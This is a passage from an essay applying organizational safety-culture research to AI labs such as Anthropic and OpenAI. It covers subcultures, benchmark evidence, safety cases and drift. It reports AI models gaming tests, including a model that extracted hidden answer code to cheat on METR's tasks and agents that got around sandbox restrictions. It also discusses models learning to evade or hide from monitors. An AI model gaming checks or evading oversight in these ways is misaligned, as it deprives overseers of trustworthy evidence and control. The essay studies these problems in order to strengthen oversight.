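On the functionalist view, an AI lab could adopt a nuclear plant's safety practices and adjust the details. An interpretive researcher would expect the lab to copy the wording more easily than the meaning. A control room operator who stops to question a procedure may know which accident led to it, while a lab engineer who receives a similar procedure from a consultant may see it as something to get through before the real work starts. Researchers concerned with power would ask whether the lab had copied the authority too. A lab might adopt the "questioning attitude",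 which is the easier part, without giving any tester authority comparable to that of plant operators who can shut down a reactor without asking a sales manager.

A lab could still usefully borrow a practice from nuclear power if it explained the accident behind it and let its engineers rewrite the practice for their own hazards. The successful Dutch projects suggest that talking the practice through would be an important part of the work.

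### What a visitor would have seen at NASA

A visitor who rated NASA's booster program in 1984 would have found documented procedures, careful tests and signed risk assessments. Engineers would have said sincerely that safety came first. The program might have scored well on most of the traits in the IAEA's list.

Vaughan's work suggests that an outsider can judge an organization's culture, although interpretive researchers sometimes conclude that only someone who has spent years inside can do so. She relied on documents and interviews, but she compared decisions over many years. Someone who visits for a week sees mainly the current standard and can't tell how much it has changed.

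A visitor to an AI lab could use her method. The visitor would choose one kind of warning, such as an agent trying to get around its restrictions, and collect every decision the lab had made about it, from the earliest model to the latest. For each decision, the visitor would note how much misbehavior the lab accepted, what evidence it relied on, who objected and who had the final say. If the accepted level had risen with every model, the visitor would ask the engineers what they had learned that justified the increase.

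## Does an AI lab have one culture or several?

A lab's engineers, its testers and the managers who approve launches might give different accounts of how the lab makes decisions about misbehaving agents. This could mean that the lab has one culture that is hard to measure, or that it has several. Researchers call the assumptions and practices that one group shares, but the whole organization doesn't, a subculture.

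### Martin's three perspectives

Joanne Martin, in *Cultures in Organizations*, sorted studies of organizational culture by what they do with disagreement and ambiguity.

| Perspective | Who agrees | What happens to ambiguity | What a researcher might notice when an AI lab delays a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Everyone | Researchers leave it out | Staff at every level call the delay proof that safety comes first |
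| Differentiation | Members of the same subculture | It lies between subcultures | Testers call the delay a success, and sales staff call it a failure |
| Fragmentation | Different people on each issue, and not for long | It is the main subject | Many staff aren't sure why the launch slipped, and change their minds as they hear more |

In one story Martin uses as an example, a 22-year-old IBM guard named Lucille Berger refused to let the company's president, Thomas Watson, into a secure area because he was wearing the wrong badge. Watson waited while someone fetched the right one. Martin and three colleagues once read the story as evidence that IBM's rules applied to everyone. Martin later pointed out that they had assumed it had only one meaning, the one top management would have wanted.

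The details allow other readings. Berger remembered trembling, and someone hissed at her, "Don't you know who he is?" Perhaps the guards thought the rule outweighed rank and Watson's companions disagreed, which would be differentiation. Or perhaps nobody knew whether the rule covered the president until Watson raised his hand for silence, which is closer to fragmentation.

Martin regarded the three perspectives as frameworks that researchers impose on a company, not as types of company or stages that companies pass through. She expected equally careful researchers to reach different conclusions, partly because people would tell them different things. A tester at an AI lab may well be franker with another tester than with a consultant hired by the chief executive.

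Martin placed much of Schein's work in the integration perspective. Schein looked for basic assumptions, which he said hardly vary within a group. Martin called this kind of reasoning somewhat tautological. If culture is by definition what everyone shares, no investigator can find that a company's culture divides it.

### Three safety cultures in a Danish company

In *Integration, differentiation and ambiguity in safety cultures*, Richter and Koch (2004) applied a version of Martin's scheme to Danish manufacturers. They used ethnography, the close study of a group's way of life, to learn what work, hazards and accidents meant to people. They concluded that we usually need to distinguish several safety cultures within a manufacturing company.

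In one case they found three cultures, which they named Production, Welfare and Master. People in the Production culture accepted risk and believed that skilful workers were not in danger. People in the other two considered risk unacceptable, but those in Welfare aimed to act before accidents, while those in Master reacted to them. The three cultures had some things in common, and the boundaries between them were not always clear.

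Suppose a worker at such a company cuts his hand on a machine. His colleagues in the Production culture might decide that he wasn't skilled enough and that nothing needs to change. Those in the Master culture might want a guard fitted to that machine, and those in the Welfare culture might want to check all the other machines too. A survey asking whether accidents matter would probably miss this disagreement.

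The case shows that a single company can have several safety cultures, but not how many an AI lab has. Other researchers might have drawn the boundaries between those cultures differently.

### Operators, engineers and executives

In *Three Cultures of Management*, Schein (1996) argued that every organization contains three subcultures, and that two of them, the engineers' and the executives', come from occupations that extend far beyond the organization.

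Operators do the organization's everyday work, such as flying planes or running reactors. They learn that no rulebook covers everything, so they rely on teamwork and improvisation. Engineers design the technology and prefer solutions that don't depend on people. During a landing in Seattle, Schein overheard two engineers agree that the cockpit crew was unnecessary. Executives have to keep the organization financially healthy. They manage too many people to know them all, so they depend on reports and control systems.

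Schein thought each culture was right about its own job, but the same event can mean different things to each. At a car company, one development team began reporting design problems as soon as it found them, instead of waiting until it had solutions. Senior managers saw how many problems it was reporting and decided that the team was out of control. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at considerably lower cost. The managers credited themselves with restoring control, then disbanded the team. Managers at an AI lab could likewise see a testing team as out of control, and disband it, if it reports 40 faults early while another team reports three just before launch.

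Rank can have a similar effect. Before one air crash, a flight engineer shouted for several minutes that the plane was running out of fuel, while the pilot kept circling and working on a landing gear problem. When researchers recreated the situation in a simulator, pilots took notice only if the person shouting was a pilot of equal or higher rank. Schein thought a pilot could dismiss the natural engineering remedy, another warning light, as a malfunction.

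He also warned that executives and engineers learn more from their peers elsewhere than from their subordinates. Even if one executive comes to understand the operators, the next one probably won't.

These well-chosen examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Schein didn't compare organizations where the three cultures understood each other with ones where they didn't. He also admitted that operator culture was the hardest to describe, because it develops locally.

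### Who is the operator in an AI lab?

The people who design a reactor seldom run it, but a researcher at an AI lab may choose a training method, start the run, watch it overnight and then help judge whether the model is safe. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a 2023 report from inside Anthropic, describes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger working on a hazard he wanted to study, a version of the company's model Claude that would deceive its users, to find out which training methods could remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physics professor, led a meeting where he questioned Hubinger's hypothesis, so an executive was doing what Schein would class as an engineer's job.

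With this arrangement, less gets lost between departments, but there may be nobody in the operator's role to tell the designer that the design doesn't work in practice.

Some staff do resemble operators, such as the people who watch for misuse after a launch. OpenAI had few of them. Its Trust and Safety team had barely a dozen people when ChatGPT became popular, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that summarized Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*. AI is also taking over part of the operators' work. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes. Agents that run experiments may free researchers for other work, but those researchers then get less of the practical experience that Schein valued in operators.

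Schein's model also has the awkward implication that safety researchers and the colleagues who make AI models more capable should both belong to the engineering culture, because occupational cultures come from shared education and work. The larger gap should then be between these two groups and the executives.

The executives are unusual too, because Anthropic's founders still run it. Schein made an exception for founders, who often have a broader focus than chief executives promoted through the ranks. But Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so its founders now answer to the kind of investors who preoccupy Schein's executives. That day Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*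 (2026). The seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes, as NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports, so they can keep this promise even if other shareholders object. Whether they do would become clear if safety required a long delay that hurt the share price.

### The groups at OpenAI

Hao reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described rival groups within the company. Intelligibberish lists three groups from her book: exploratory research, which pushed capabilities forward; safety, which tried to prevent catastrophes; and startup, which wanted to sell products as fast as possible.

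Hao, interviewed by Hendrix in *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023), described how two factions at the company reacted to ChatGPT. The commercial faction saw ChatGPT's success as a reason to launch more products. The other saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and took this as a reason to slow down. This is a clear example of differentiation, because each faction took the same event as confirmation of what it already believed.

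Some evidence also supports integration. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book, Hao (2025) argues that the two sides had more in common than they admitted. Both increasingly treated artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, as inevitable, and both thought people who shared their views should control it. A researcher who studied only the quarrel would have missed these shared beliefs.

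The same chapter contains evidence for fragmentation. Code generation and training on human feedback began as safety projects and later helped make OpenAI a commercial success. Someone who worked on human feedback could therefore reasonably have belonged to the safety group, the product group or both. Many people were also unsure which side Altman was on, because he had seemed sympathetic to each.

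All this evidence is about the past, and it has limits. The article Hao discussed with Hendrix drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. It appeared days after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, when people had good reason to see the company as divided into sides. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI had also hired hundreds of people since releasing ChatGPT, often with backgrounds in product, sales or marketing. The factions may therefore have differed in when their members joined as well as in the work they did.

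### Anthropic around its listing

Amodei describes Anthropic much as an integration researcher would. He says employees share the same values, and that whether the task is training a model, meeting a safety objective or building a product, "the whole company comes together to make it happen". *Don't apply to Anthropic if you're only 'technically talented'*, the Indian Express article that quotes him, also reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, so at least 82 percent of its staff at that point had joined in the previous 21 months.

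Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives a less harmonious account. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center" and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

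Five people's accounts can show that some insiders are worried, but not how 5,300 employees are divided. The company's reply doesn't show this either, since it mostly restates an aim. Nolan also describes a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters and criticism from safety researchers at other organizations. These are signs of a split between Anthropic and its former allies rather than among its staff.

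Other observers disagree about what the staff believe. Mowshowitz finds the safety culture strongest among the technical staff and says much of the company doesn't share it. The NDTV columnist heard from former employees that the house view on existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity, was hard to contradict. Both could be right, since employees might all accept the house view that AI is extremely dangerous and still disagree about whether Anthropic can handle the danger.

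One person can also hold beliefs that support opposite actions. Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, writes that Amodei seems convinced both that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that humanity's survival depends on Anthropic building it before less responsible competitors. An employee who believed both would have reasons to slow down and to hurry, and might side with the testers on one launch and with the product team on the next. Fragmentation describes this better than a conflict between two groups does.

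Amodei's public argument with Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, shows how easily people select evidence for a single story. Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that included $500 billion in computing deals and the weaker pledge to pause. Amodei answered with sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. He also conceded some mistakes, according to Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange. But both lists were meant to show what Anthropic is really like, not to find out whether different parts of the company behave differently.

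### How to show that safety and product staff disagree

An investigator should check, rather than assume, whether safety staff want to wait, product staff want to launch, and capabilities researchers want to build something bigger. This is especially important where many people do more than one of these jobs.

Suppose a researcher asks 120 safety staff and 120 product staff at a lab whether they would delay a launch over a particular test result. The researcher also records whether each person joined before or after a hiring boom.

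| | Veterans who would delay | Newcomers who would delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 80 of 100 | 4 of 20 | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Product staff | 16 of 20 | 20 of 100 | 36 of 120 (30%) |

The division in this example is between veterans and newcomers. In both departments, 80 percent of veterans and 20 percent of newcomers would delay. The department totals seem to show two occupational subcultures only because the lab hired mostly product staff during the boom. A workshop to reconcile safety with product would be aimed at the wrong groups.

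The investigator could then ask the same people about other issues, such as how much to tell outside evaluators and how to divide computing power. If the same people agree with each other each time, and an agreement index shows consensus within each group, differentiation describes the lab well. If the groups change with the issue, fragmentation describes it better. The investigator's choice of questions already reflects a perspective, as Martin might object, but the answers can still show that the investigator was wrong about who agrees with whom.

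### What "a strong safety culture" has to specify

In the integration perspective, a "strong" culture tends to mean a widely shared one, while in everyday speech it means a good one. A culture can be widely shared without being good, as when a whole lab wrongly trusts its sandboxes. Someone who says a lab has a strong safety culture should therefore say which meaning they intend.

People who describe a lab's culture should say whose culture it is and when they observed it. Most praise and criticism of labs leaves this out. An exception is Vendrov (2026), who says in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that he is describing one junior employee's experience between October 2022 and May 2023, and that Anthropic is now "a massive organization with many silos and secrets".

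Finally, the claim needs to specify a hazard, some conduct that an outsider could check, and a result that would count against it. For example, a lab might claim that between January and June, every team running agents with internet access stopped the run within an hour whenever monitoring failed, even if this delayed a launch. One run that continued for three hours after monitoring failed would disprove it. The claim would not cover the teams that train models or decide on launches, so the lab would have to make separate claims about them.

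## How do machine learning researchers decide what counts as evidence of safety?

A lab can check its logs to see whether every team stopped its agents when monitoring failed. A claim that a new model is safe is harder to check, because people first have to agree on what would count as evidence. Researchers in different fields settle such questions in different ways. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina (1999) used the term "epistemic cultures" for the practices by which researchers in a field decide what they know, and her book *Epistemic Cultures* compares those practices in particle physics and molecular biology.

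### Physicists study their errors, and biologists try again

Particle physicists rarely encounter the things they study. Knorr Cetina's earlier paper on the same two fields, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, describes two large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Between 1987 and 1990 they collected data in only four periods of about four months each. The physicists spent more time designing their detectors, building them and learning how they behaved than they spent on data.

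In particle physics experiments, other events can hide or imitate the particle that physicists want to find. In one search in the early 1980s, they kept fewer than one event in ten billion interactions. Physicists told Knorr Cetina that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". Before publishing a result, they estimate how often the detector misses a real particle and how wrong their own corrections might be. When they refine an analysis, the list of possible errors often gets longer. They also count disagreement between theories as an error. In 1991, there were about 45 competing descriptions of how matter is distributed inside a proton, and physicists preferred to run a calculation with all of them and report the spread of the answers.

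If physicists search for a particle and don't find it, they publish a limit, such as the mass below which they consider the particle unlikely to exist.

When an experiment fails, molecular biologists instead try several variations of the procedure and keep whichever one works. Knorr Cetina called this "blind variation" because they don't first find out what went wrong. She did not think the method was inferior, since molecular biology had been very successful and a long study of a poorly understood organism may not get far. She also thought a field's habits depend on one another, so biologists who wanted to work like physicists would have to change many habits at once.

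### How benchmarks became the usual evidence

Machine learning researchers often keep a training method because it improves results, and may explain why it works only years later or not at all. They compare their results in public using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) traces benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s. As the statistician David Donoho describes it in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), organizers publish training data, competitors use it to build programs that make predictions, and a referee scores the programs on test data the competitors haven't seen. The program with the best score wins, and competitors don't have to explain why their programs work.

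Benchmarks let an unknown researcher beat a famous one, and let people who disagree about theory agree on who won. Later researchers relaxed the rules by putting test data online, where anyone could adjust a program until it did well on those items. Statisticians would have kept the data secret. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

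In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson draw on interviews and computational analysis to argue that the focus on ever-larger deep learning models brought great achievements but hindered progress on explaining how models work and on preventing harm. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes their argument that several rival methods faded after about 2014, partly because the usual benchmarks suited deep learning, where researchers can reliably improve a score by making the model bigger. A researcher who needs a record score to publish well will usually find it safer to improve a proven method than to invent a new one.

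Machine learning research was seldom judged by the harm it might do. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Abeba Birhane and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Fifteen percent explained how the work related to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed its possible negative effects. The figures are out of date, since labs now publish long safety reports with their models, but many of today's senior researchers learned what a good paper looks like during those years.

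Benchmark results can also be fragile. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should judge ideas rather than scores, cites evidence that the choice of test set often affects a method's ranking more than the method itself does. Changing only the random numbers that start a training run can shift a score by more than the reported improvement. A physicist would expect estimates of both effects alongside the result.

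A safety benchmark may also measure something other than the hazard. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that health services used to find the patients most in need of extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a substitute for how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but didn't notice this, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

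In most sciences, somebody other than the inventor usually decides how to judge an invention. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that AI research is stuck in "a closed cycle", in which the people who build systems also decide how to evaluate them.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, a model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

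OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. More basically, perplexity measures ability rather than safety, so a lab could use it to decide when it needs more evidence of safety, but not as that evidence. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it wants a model that crosses the first limit to be tested for whether people can still monitor it.

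### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

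METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
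|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same. For example, suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 67 percent if the tester ignores the attempts with cheating. Its time horizon is less than a day under the first rule and more than a day under the other two, but few of METR's tasks are long enough to show how much more.

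The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A manager who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the model can't copy the answer on a job that has no answer key. Someone assessing whether the model could escape from a sandbox might be more interested in the cheating, since finding hidden code is a relevant skill. A chart that showed only the 11.3-hour figure would not be enough for either of them.

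METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. That was a reasonable judgment, and Knorr Cetina's physicists might also have published all three figures. But the trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it, and those are the models evaluations most need to detect.

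METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

METR argues that a low count of detected misbehavior could mean either that little occurred or that the monitor missed it, and that testers can't tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems. Physicists have a similar problem with detectors that miss particles. A lab could borrow their approach by planting 50 known cases of misbehavior in its records. If the monitor catches 45 of them, or 90 percent, the lab can estimate from nine real detections that there were about ten real cases. But if real misbehavior is better hidden than the planted cases and the monitor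 catches only 30 percent of it, the estimate should be about 30. The method depends on the planted cases being as hard to detect as real ones, and the lab would know to question that assumption.

### The AI safety community and its critics

The AI safety community taught some people at AI labs how to think about evidence. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace this community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and to the study of risks to human survival. Its members develop ideas through web forums, forecasts and prize competitions as well as research.

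This community worries most about disasters that haven't happened, so it can't wait for accident statistics. Its members reason about what a capable system might do, estimate how likely it is, and sometimes build a small version of the hazard, such as the deliberately deceptive Claude that Hubinger studied at Anthropic. These methods let people take a danger seriously before anyone has died from it. But a forecast about an unprecedented event may go uncorrected for decades, and people who read the same forums can mistake agreement for confirmation.

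Kroll and colleagues quote Ahmed's paper as saying that the community has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and doesn't engage with outside work. They themselves argue that danger comes from how models, people, incentives and organizations interact in a particular setting, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. They therefore reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself, especially when it draws attention away from existing systems. They also think people wrongly assume that AI is too new for the lessons of older industries to apply.

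Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, partly agrees with both sides. He wants labs to hire people from aviation and nuclear power. But in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, he called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering problem and said "we don't know how". Mowshowitz thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for AI far more capable than people.

Researchers disagree about how much future AI accidents will resemble earlier industrial ones. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle this, because it involved both agents that got around their restrictions, which the AI safety community had warned about, and a badly secured test, which is a familiar kind of engineering failure. The critics are right that a model's test results can't establish the safety of the organization using it. But they go too far in dismissing hypothetical systems,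 because engineers have to consider hazards before building something, and an AI lab's next model is hypothetical until the lab builds it.

### What a safety case adds to a score

Older industries often use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A benchmark score measures how a model did on certain items. The writer of a safety case has to explain why that score, along with other evidence, justifies a particular use.

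Suppose a lab wants to train an agent for four weeks by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A very short safety case might go like this:

1. The claim is that no agent will reach the internet during these four weeks.
2. The claim assumes that the training computers have no outside connection and that nobody will add one.
3. As evidence, a red team, whose job is to attack the system, spent two weeks trying to get out and failed. The monitor also caught 45 of 50 planted escape attempts.
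4. An objector points out that the agent may become better at escaping as training goes on.
5. The lab responds by repeating the attacks every three days with the latest version, and by agreeing to stop the run if one succeeds.

A 95 percent score on an obedience test could appear under the third step, but it wouldn't resolve the objection in the fourth.

Context matters because evidence that one system is safe may not apply to another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about them. After a series of fatal accidents, the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

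On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in capability brings new kinds of complexity.

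The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what OpenAI thinks such a case should cover. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and use versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or their release to customers.

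OpenAI also proposed that several senior leaders review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Performance reviews for the leaders in charge of a run would take into account its safety case and any incidents.

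By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases (details in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Each model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September proposals might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if the company fully carried them out.

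Unlike a benchmark, the proposals give objections some force. The main danger is that the writers decide first that the run should go ahead and then look for support. Several vetoes help less if everyone who holds one wants the model finished. The lab could ask a separate team to write the best case against the run, and give the reviewers both documents. Outsiders would also need to read some of the arguments, since they can learn little about the quality of a safety case from knowing that it exists.

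### Accidents that follow from reasonable beliefs

People can have sound reasons to believe something about a technology and still be wrong, so even a careful argument can rest on a false assumption. The sociologist John Downer (2011) called accidents caused this way epistemic accidents.

Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, a large part of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant, but the pilots managed to land. Engineers had expected any tear in the metal skin to stop at the nearest reinforcement and open a small flap that would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks had joined up. Downer argued that the engineers' belief was reasonable given their tests and experience. The official investigators put more of the blame on the airline, whose maintenance staff had failed to find the damage.

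Downer's idea implies that engineers can't remove every false assumption by testing more, because each test depends on assumptions about which conditions matter. He expected accidents caused by false assumptions to be more common in innovative technologies, where people have less experience to correct those assumptions. An AI lab changes its models every few months and has little accident data, so it is likely to lack that experience often.

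The idea is also easy to misuse, because almost any organization can call its mistake reasonable. At Chernobyl, the operators' belief about the control rods was reasonable, but the failure of people elsewhere to correct a known flaw was not, and both contributed to the explosion.

OpenAI's existing tests missed failures in its long-horizon model, possibly because of a reasonable but false belief that the tests covered what mattered. That explanation holds if nobody had reason to expect the failures, but not if a tester predicted them and managers ignored her. OpenAI has since revised another belief, saying the Hugging Face break-in showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. In each case, an investigator would want to see what people wrote before the event, including any doubts.

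People can't foresee each of these accidents, but they can limit the damage from being wrong. The lab in the earlier example might keep anything dangerous out of the agent's reach even if it has excellent evidence that its sandbox works. It would also need what Reason called a learning culture to draw lessons from any surprise.

### Which research habits help?

Machine learning researchers criticize each other's work quickly and in public. Much of the evidence against benchmarks comes from within the field, and a junior researcher can embarrass a famous group by showing that its result depended on a lucky choice of test set. This openness to criticism resembles the questioning attitude in the IAEA's list of traits. But researchers can't criticize the many methods that labs keep secret. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its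 post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Replication has the same limitation. A university group can rerun a small experiment, but it can't afford to train a frontier model again to see whether the second copy misbehaves in the same way. Labs could repeat each other's safety tests more cheaply if they shared the tests and agreed beforehand on how to score cheating.

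Red-teaming is the habit closest to the physicists' long study of their own equipment. OpenAI says it now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its training systems. When such a team fails, the lab should report an upper limit on the chance of escape, as physicists report a limit when they don't find a particle. If 300 independent attempts produce no escape, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 escapes. The limit holds only for attackers no better than the ones in the test.

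Changing things until the result improves is the habit that has served machine learning best, and it may also be the most dangerous. A biologist can safely work this way because cells don't learn to pass her tests, but a model can. Suppose an AI lab's monitor flags 40 of a model's answers in every 1,000, and the lab keeps training the model until the monitor flags none. The model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and the score is the same either way.

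Many researchers know that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable as evidence of safety. METR praised OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning, because such training could teach the models to conceal their intentions. OpenAI's guidelines also say that automated graders should not see that reasoning. A lab could go further by keeping a second monitor that nobody uses in training and that the training team can't consult. It would have to use that monitor sparingly, because the monitor becomes less useful as an independent check each time engineers change the model in response to its alarms.

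## Which assumptions behind these models fail in an AI lab?

The people who built the main models of safety culture never had to allow for a technology that learns to pass its tests. They also took six things for granted about the organizations they studied:

- people understand the hazard
- small failures happen often enough to learn from
- work follows stable procedures
- the people who run a system are not the people who designed it
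- an outside regulator sets a minimum standard
- people do the work.

None of these assumptions was entirely true even in older industries. The operators at Chernobyl, for example, didn't understand their own control rods. A false assumption also matters less if a lab can do without it, so some writers think most of the older lessons still apply.

### The case for carrying the models over

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI developers should copy high-reliability organizations, which study every near miss and rehearse for surprises. They thought organizational habits matter even more when nobody fully understands the technology. They also cautioned that these habits alone would not be enough for AI.

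Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems controlled partly by software. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and the organizations around it. High reliability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A server that delivers every software package an AI agent requests is perfectly reliable, but it may also give the agent a way out of its sandbox. Her other lessons are that:

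- a chain of events can't adequately explain an accident
- probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk
- operators' errors come from their working environment
- reliable software can still be unsafe
- systems tend to drift towards higher risk
- blame is the enemy of safety.

None of this depends on the technology being old or well understood.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI labs and describes four mechanisms that help an organization drift towards failure.

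| Mechanism | An earlier example | What they see in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution | Challenger | Companies compete with each other, and the US competes with China |
| Past success gives false assurance | Challenger | Each launch without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve |
| The division of labor keeps information from people who could act on it | The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence launch decisions |
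| Independent oversight erodes | The Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety analysis | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organizations may have had all four mechanisms without a disaster.

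Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of the analogy. The full evidence for drift exists only after an accident. Until then, the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies could equally mean that labs are learning under difficult conditions. The AI safety community is also more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues think awareness isn't enough while the structures stay the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

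These models suggest a partial test. Policy revisions that respond to new information about safety suggest that a lab is learning, while revisions that follow competitive events suggest drift. By this test, Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause looks like drift, because the company justified it by what rivals might do. OpenAI's tightening of its training rules after the Hugging Face break-in looks like learning. But two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and a company could fail the test even if it had a good reason to respond to rivals.

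David Manheim, who also wants a safety culture in AI, gave several reasons in 2023 to expect difficulty. People take more care when they are regularly reminded of a hazard or could be hurt themselves. Pilots share the risk of a crash with their passengers, but most harm from AI would be rare, happen in the future or affect someone else. AI developers also inherited norms from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from startups that value speed. He also said that companies weren't hiring people who care about safety culture. That is less convincing now that the major labs have substantial safety teams, although Robinson's remark that he never met a colleague from aviation or nuclear power suggests that Manheim still has a point.

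### Does anyone understand the hazard?

INSAG's definition of safety culture requires people to give each issue the attention its significance warrants, which assumes they can judge that significance. Manheim notes that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI researchers don't have. Barkett and colleagues add that an engineer can measure the damage to a rubber seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning sign or normal.

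Leveson's approach partly solves this problem. She defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Engineers can rule out such a state without predicting exactly how the accident would happen. For example, a password that works outside the sandbox is a hazard if an agent can read it, whatever anyone believes about the agent's intentions. The lab can forbid such passwords.

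As Dobbe explains, anyone controlling a process needs a goal with safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. A lab that trains an agent overnight can set limits, stop the run and record what happens. Its model of the agent is the weakest of the four, because nobody can reliably predict what the agent will learn. Leveson thinks accidents often happen because the controller's model doesn't match the process.

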